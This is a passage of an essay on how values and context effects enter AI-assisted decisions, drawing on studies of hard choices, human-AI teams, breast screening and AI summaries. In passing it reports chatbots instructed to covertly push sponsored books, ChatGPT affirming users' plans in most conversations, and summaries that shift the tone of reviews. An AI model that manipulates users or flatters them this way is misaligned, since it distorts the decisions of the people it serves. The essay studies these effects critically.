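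Advisers often cannot simply report a number. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy-makers, partly by considering how they have to communicate their results. For example, an adviser who has to call a flood either "likely" or "unlikely" must decide which mistake would be worse when the probability is near the boundary. The same problem arises when a chatbot answers a medical question in a sentence.

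### Choosing what to report

Scientists also use values when they choose which problems to study. Rudner thought this was a weak argument for his conclusion, because opponents could reply that the choice comes before the science. This choice matters more when a machine informs a person's decision, because the person can weigh only what she is shown.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a project that comes close to the ideal division of labour. Dimitris Bertsimas and his colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. For each policy they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance, and how transplants were divided between more and less severely ill patients. They identified the policies that others dominated and left the choice among the rest to policy-makers.

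Even so, the list of outcomes reflects a view about what matters. If it had left out regional differences, a policy whose main advantage was fairness between regions might have looked worse than another on every remaining measure, like the dominated options that experimenters use as decoys. A program that shortens a long list to three options has a similar influence, because it selects the third option.

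Values can also enter when people define what the machine predicts. An employer looking for the best candidate has to weigh productivity, reliability and moral goodness. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, the philosopher Ruth Chang observed that developers often use a stand-in for this trade-off, such as how closely a CV resembles those of successful existing employees. The resulting score reflects the employer's earlier opinions about who counts as successful, even though it looks like a prediction about the candidate.

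### Do people have values to report?

The biopsy example assumed that the first patient knew a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. Paul Slovic, John Payne and other psychologists doubt that people usually have such numbers in mind. They think people often construct their preferences when asked for them, using whatever the question makes prominent. In experiments Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in the early 1970s, many people chose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. A question about price seems to draw attention to the size of the prize. Payne and his colleagues found that people also change how they choose to suit the task, for example by ruling out options based on a single feature when there are many options to compare.

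Others think that people have stable values but that questions measure them badly. In the 1990s the economist Charles Plott proposed that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback, and that inconsistent answers to unfamiliar questions are early mistakes. Liu and Trueblood found with small paid jobs that practice does not always remove context effects. Still, both views may be partly right. A patient may have a lasting dread of hospitals but no settled idea of how many days in one she would accept for a slightly better chance of survival.

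The two views lead to different ways of asking her. If her values are stable, the questioner should try to cancel the distortions by asking in several formats, such as survival rates and mortality rates, and averaging the answers. A machine could then reuse the result in later decisions. If she constructs her values as she answers, the average doesn't reveal a value she already held, and whoever wrote the questions helped shape her answer. The questioner should then help her construct it well by showing her what would follow from each possible answer and letting her revise her own. The best available test is whether she still endorses her answer after considering the alternatives. An answer she gave last year may not apply to a new decision.

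Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, argues that people sometimes create values by deciding, for instance when they settle how much financial security matters to them compared with satisfying work. Watching their earlier behaviour would not reveal a commitment they had not yet made.

Even their later behaviour may be hard to interpret. Wang points out that someone who chooses to holiday in Lisbon rather than Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over. A machine that learns only from the choice cannot distinguish these cases. This problem affects a lot of current research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on giving AI systems human values, found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

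Unstable answers do not always matter, however. When the chance of malignancy is 30 percent, a biopsy is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If a patient says four times as bad under one wording of the question and nine times under another, the biopsy is the better choice either way. If she says one and nine, the decision depends on the wording, and the program could warn her of that.

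### When neither option is better

In some choices, a person may understand her values well and still find that they do not favour either option. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, illustrates this with someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and makes three judgements:

1. Neither the sorbet nor the pie tastes better to her.
2. The pie tastes better with whipped cream than without.
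3. The pie with cream still does not taste better to her than the sorbet.

If the sorbet and the plain pie were equally tasty, anything tastier than the plain pie would also be tastier than the sorbet. The pie with cream is tastier than the plain pie but not tastier than the sorbet, so the sorbet and the plain pie are not equal, although neither is better. Chang describes such options as "on a par", meaning that they are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. She thinks many choices between careers, partners and places to live are like this. A slightly higher salary, for example, need not make a career in law better than one in philosophy.

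On her account, a difference in value has both a size and a direction when one option is better, and neither when the options are equal. When the options are on a par, the difference has a size but no direction. A pair of ordinary scores can't represent this, because either one score is higher or the two are equal.

Chang thinks a person can settle such a choice by committing to something about one of the options, like the intellectual excitement of philosophy. The commitment gives her a new reason to choose that option. Otherwise she can drift, for instance by going to law school to please her parents.

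The desserts also have the same structure as an attraction experiment. The pie with cream dominates the plain pie, but neither pie dominates the sorbet. If all three are on the menu, some people may choose the pie with cream because it is obviously better than the plain pie. In Chang's terms, that seems closer to drifting than to committing. Decoys most influence people without a clear preference, so hard choices may be especially vulnerable to them.

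In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will make many choices for people, not just give them information, but wants machines to recognise hard choices and involve a human. She argues that when options are on a par, the relation between them never justifies flipping a coin, although it doesn't make a coin flip wrong when options are uncertain, incomparable or vaguely defined.

*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her one-year project to build simplified versions of such systems. In recruitment, the software would flag a hard choice between candidates, and the hiring committee would say which values mattered most. The committee's answer would also change how the algorithm handled later cases.

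Chang's argument does not show that people would choose more accurately than machines. In *Hard Choices* she says that drifting is also a rational response, because neither option is the wrong one, so a machine could pick either without picking a worse one. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, she compares a machine that decides for us to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor. Medicine might be a good career, but a child who always follows her parents' wishes gives up some of her ability to shape her own life. This is a strong reason to let people choose their own careers, but a weaker reason to involve a hiring committee, whose commitment shapes somebody else's career.

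### Ignorance or vagueness?

Critics of Chang's account can reply that one dessert is better, or that the two are equal, and the taster cannot tell. Chang answers that people have authority, within a margin of error, over what tastes better to them. If the whipped cream makes too small a difference to notice, she says, we can add more until the pie has definitely improved.

This does not fully answer the objection, because people can probably compare two slices of pie more precisely than pie with sorbet. Suppose the taster can detect a difference of 1 point between two slices of pie, but only a difference of more than 10 points between pie and sorbet. If the cream adds 3 points, she will make all three of Chang's judgements even if the plain pie and the sorbet are equal. To rule that out, the cream would have to add more than 10 points, and then she might find that the pie with cream tastes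 better than the sorbet.

Wang defends the existence of hard choices with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. The choice would remain hard even if he knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. So the difficulty doesn't come from ignorance of the consequences, though it might come from not knowing how much each of them matters. Wang reports that only a minority of philosophers think hard choices are hard because of ignorance.

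Vagueness is a more popular explanation. The word "tall" has no sharp boundary, so some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. "Better" may be vague in the same way. If it is indeterminate whether the pie is better than the sorbet, a little cream may leave it indeterminate, which would explain the dessert example without a fourth relation. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, distinguishes a soft form of incommensurateness, which is vagueness, from a hard form, which is not. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts Broome's view that vagueness leaves no room for the hard form, and presents a model that allows both.

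Elson (2017) argues in *Incommensurability as vagueness* that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases, but says the view has not proved popular. Chang, however, says in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that most writers on the subject favour some kind of indeterminacy, usually vagueness, although she rejects it.

Chang's main reply is that people may settle vague cases arbitrarily, whereas it would be wrong to choose a career by flipping a coin. But the seriousness of the choice could explain why a coin seems wrong. Wang thinks that the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona can have the same structure as the student's choice, yet picking either city arbitrarily seems fine. Chang can answer that saving time justifies flipping a coin when little is at stake. This answer is consistent with her view, but it makes people's reactions to coin flips weak evidence for parity,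 because the stakes could explain those reactions whether the case involves parity or vagueness.

What a machine should do depends on which explanation is correct. If people are ignorant, it should collect more evidence or ask better questions. If "better" is vague, somebody with authority has to draw a line, and could do so in advance for many similar cases. If the options are on a par in Chang's sense, the machine should put each particular choice to a person, who can commit to one option but does not have to.

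### Finding the hard cases

A machine could flag many of these hard choices without anyone settling the philosophical dispute. Most current systems add up weighted scores, which always produces a ranking or a tie. Others list every option that no rival dominates, but this does not separate hard choices from easy ones, because an undominated option can still be clearly worse than another.

Wang suggests using several sets of weights and flagging a choice when they produce different winners. Suppose Barcelona scores 9 for architecture and 4 for cheapness, while Lisbon scores 5 and 8. With 60 percent of the weight on architecture and 40 percent on cheapness, Barcelona wins by 7.0 to 6.2. With those weights reversed, Lisbon wins by 6.8 to 6.0. If Lisbon's score for cheapness rises to 8.5, the two sets of weights still produce different winners, so the method passes the same test as the desserts.

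Somebody still has to decide which weights are reasonable. A range that is too narrow would hide hard choices, and one that is too wide would flag almost everything. The disagreement would also look the same if one set of weights were correct but nobody knew which. Wang stresses that these are different situations, but people could not tell them apart from the flag alone.

There may also be no time to ask anyone. Wang notes that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous and would defeat the car's purpose. People may even delegate some decisions to machines when human input would improve them, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) show with a model in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*.

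Engineers supply a self-driving car's values in advance. The planning software adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and other aims, and engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably. According to Wang, nobody claims that these weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk among road users, but they affect how the car distributes that risk on every journey.

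## Does a human final decision correct for context effects?

A self-driving car often has to act before anyone could overrule it, but many AI systems only give advice and leave the final decision to a person. That person may catch the system's errors, and may know what the people affected want, as a doctor does after talking to an 88-year-old patient about staying out of hospital. She may also have the authority to decide and be accountable for the result, like a judge or an elected official.

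A person's authority to make a final decision does not depend on how well she judges. A patient, for example, may refuse a biopsy for a poor reason. But she can correct errors and act on people's wishes only if she recognizes those errors and understands those wishes, and a decoy or a slanted summary can interfere with both. Expecting to justify a decision may even make decoys more effective, since Simonson found a stronger attraction effect among people who expected to do so.

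### How well do people correct AI advice?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. The loss was 0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, while creation tasks, such as writing a text, showed a gain of 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

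A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of these systems. This helped when people were better at the task than the AI and hurt when they were worse. In one experiment, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and people using the AI with 69 percent. In another experiment by the same researchers, people identified bird species in photographs with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent.

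A reviewer who improves the results of one AI system can worsen those of a more accurate one. Suppose she corrects half of a system's mistakes but also overrules a tenth of its correct answers. If the system is right in 80 of 100 cases, she corrects 10 answers and spoils 8, leaving 82 right. If a better system is right in 90 cases, she corrects 5 and spoils 9 at the same rates, leaving 86 right.

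Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found and analysed 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. The pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

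Both analyses required a numerical measure of performance, so they reveal little about whether a person adds knowledge of what others want.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments with doctors. In one, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. In another, 27 radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers gave the right rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 80 to 20 percent. Real systems make far fewer errors than this simulated one, so the drop may be smaller in practice. People may also be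 no more easily misled by machines than by other people, because the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally when they thought it came from a human expert.

An adviser's omissions can also affect the final decision. Sánchez describes ten British radiologists who read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent. Someone who trusts a shortlist may likewise stop looking for options that are not on it.

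### When later events can check the decision

Researchers can use breast screening to test human decisions about a fact. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the other group, the AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and also helped them detect cancers.

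A cancer that radiologists miss is often found later. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

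The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out the 20 percent increase the researchers had set as their limit. AI also cut the reading workload by 44 percent, according to Sánchez. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless tumours. No group relied on the AI alone, so the trial also cannot show what the radiologists added.

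Researchers cannot check a decision about values against a later diagnosis. Suppose a woman with a slow-growing tumour has to choose between surgery and regular check-ups. Later scans can show whether the tumour grew, but not whether she gave the right weight to the risk of dying or to the months of recovery. Researchers could ask whether she regrets her choice, but regret depends partly on luck, and the advice that influenced her choice may also affect how she judges it afterwards.

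Even in screening, facts alone cannot always determine which way of working is better. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists reread 758 examinations from ordinary screening. Half of these examinations showed cancer, although cancer is rare in ordinary screening.

| | Cancers found, out of 379 | Women correctly cleared, out of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 373 |
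| Rereading without AI | 307 | 255 |
| Rereading with AI | 284 | 326 |

The radiologists raised the alarm much more often in the set with many cancers. This looks like a context effect on a judgement of fact, although the original screening may have differed from the rereading in other ways. The change may also have been sensible, since anyone who realises that half the cases are cancers should be quicker to suspect one. When the radiologists used the AI, which its developers had calibrated for ordinary screening, they raised the alarm less often, though still more often than in the original screening. They made 71 fewer false alarms but missed 23 more cancers. If missing a cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, they did better on this set without the AI.

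### How an adviser sets the context

A person who makes the final decision still chooses among options that an adviser may have selected, ordered, recommended and described. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested several of these influences on 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book to receive. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to promote as sponsored, so on average those books were no better than the rest.

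| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade unnoticed | 40.7% |

Putting the sponsored books first in the chat made little difference, but recommending and praising them had a large effect. The warning and labels reduced that effect by less than 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the chatbot tried to persuade participants without a warning, fewer than one in four noticed any bias.

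It is harder to tell whether the participants whom the chatbot persuaded made a mistake. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and the persuaded ones kept theirs about as often as the others did. When participants learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Most of those who had kept a book therefore still kept it, either because they liked it or because the chatbot had convinced them.

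An AI-written summary is also a selection, because it can mention only some of the material it covers. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* finds that Amazon's summaries give fake reviews too much weight. It also finds that after Amazon introduced the summaries, sellers suspected of using fake reviews rose further in the sales rankings than their competitors. This evidence depends on indirect signs of which products had fake reviews.

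Summaries can also change a text's tone. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that language models changed the sentiment, for example from neutral to negative, in 26 percent of summaries. They also had 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, participants said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52 percent after reading the original review.

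The researchers chose summaries that had changed the tone drastically, so that gap is not typical. An earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), shows that the most common change in summaries of Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. Only about 1 to 2 percent of cases changed from negative to positive. Most altered summaries may therefore make people less eager to buy.

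The timing of a summary matters too. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products, including a camera and a dog leash, after reading the seller's description. They rated them again after reading an AI summary and after reading customer reviews, in one order or the other. The summary moved opinions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar influence whether people read them first or second. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even when the summary had changed their opinions more.

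This is strong evidence that order matters, but not that wording alone does. The researchers made a summary negative by changing what it claimed about the product, such as describing a camera's autofocus as slow instead of fast. A reader who believed the summary had a good reason to like the camera less.

The same is true of the summaries in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on debated health topics. Summaries that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes in the matching direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, but did not reliably change what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

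Wording may also influence judgements of fact. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), people made 2,400 judgements about claims that an AI system had reworded, for instance to sound more emotional. The wording affected how often they accepted false claims (p = .038), but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones (p = .23). The evidence of an effect on false claims is fairly weak, and the experiment does not establish that wording has no effect on true ones.

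A model's advice may reflect how the person asking framed the question. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compares language models' answers to the same scenarios in neutral, gain and loss wordings. In 1,301 of 6,644 sets of three answers, the model was uncertain when the wording was about gains but answered "no" when it was about losses. Someone who asks about losses may therefore get a more negative answer and mistake it for an independent opinion.

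### Advice on moral questions

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued for the best overall consequences. They had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots. Afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much rules influenced their judgments and by 0.98 in how much consequences did. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

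Participants answered the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. The chatbots also gave arguments, and changing one's mind because of a good argument is not an error. But the researchers randomly assigned the arguments each person heard. A hospital that chose one of these chatbots to advise its ethics committee would influence the committee's decisions, even though the members would still cast the final vote.

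In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30 percent of participants reversed a moral judgement after reading an AI system's counterargument. The experiment did not include human counterarguments, which might have had a similar effect.

Influence on opinions does not always carry over to behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. They rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but average donations did not differ significantly (£25.80 after ChatGPT's advice, £28.30 after a person's and £30.40 without advice). With groups of this size, ChatGPT could still have lowered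 donations by as much as £10.

When the researchers asked ChatGPT the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. As an adviser, it suggested about £37 on average when it named an amount, almost the same as the human advisers. It also affirmed the person's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. Although an adviser like this is unlikely to impose its own values, it is also unlikely to detect whether a decoy or a frame has already influenced the person.

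### Remedies and their costs

A decision-maker could record her priorities before she sees any options, so that no decoy can affect what she writes. Maier's experiment included a similar step: everyone who received advice first named a provisional donation. That amount accounted for about two thirds of the variation in final donations. But the researchers did not test advice without this step, so we can't tell whether it protected people or their views were just stable. Recording priorities first may also commit people before they know enough. In Liu and Trueblood's experiments, for example, doing the jobs changed which one people preferred. A sensible procedure would let people revise their priorities, although the options could then influence the revisions.

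A hiring committee could score each candidate separately and then compare them. If the ranking changed, the members would know that the comparison had caused it and could ask why. Tripathi and colleagues found that AI judges were harder to manipulate when they scored answers separately, but Jev was less accurate when it judged labels that way. People may have a similar problem, since a cyclist may not know whether nine kilograms is light for a bicycle until she sees others. Separate judgements also take longer, and they can depend on the order in which items are seen, as they did when students saw rectangles one at a time.

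An adviser could show both frames, for example by giving survival and mortality rates together. Showing both frames removed the framing effect in Druckman's version of the disease problem, but in the simulated medical decisions, people who saw both rates still leaned towards surgery. Two rates are quick to read, but the opposite version of every sentence in a long summary would take much longer, and many readers would probably skip it.

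Software could remove dominated options. Experiments that compare choices with and without a decoy, such as Brendl's with bottles of olive oil, show how much this can achieve. But removing dominated options does not prevent compromise and similarity effects, because the options that cause those effects are not dominated. The software may also remove a good option if its list of features is incomplete. For example, if the list omits fairness between regions, the software could remove a policy for sharing livers that is better only in that respect. A dominated option can also inform someone who knows only how the options rank.

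Finally, a person could decide before seeing the advice. The experiment by Wang and colleagues offers some support for this, because AI summaries had less influence on people who had already read the reviews. But everyone in it rated the product before reading a summary, so the benefit came from seeing other evidence first rather than from recording an opinion. Deciding first also takes time. The Swedish trial reduced the reading workload partly by having only one radiologist read many of the mammograms, and a full independent reading by a second radiologist would add back some of that work. A person who has already decided may also reject good advice, which could be one reason GPT-4 helped physicians so little, though the trial did not test this.

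### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for people's decisions.

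The duty does not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the obligations the European Commission proposed to delay, and the amendments are now in force. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), obligations for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices, the date is August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

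Awareness alone may not help much. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The course may have reduced the harm, but the trial can't show whether it did because every physician had taken it. The warning in the bookshop experiment also made little difference, though Article 14 would not normally cover a shopping assistant.

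Article 14 lets an overseer reject a recommendation, but that may not be enough to correct a context effect. If a recruitment system shows her three of two hundred candidates, she can reject all three, but she cannot tell whether the system left out a better one unless the employer lets her see the other applications.
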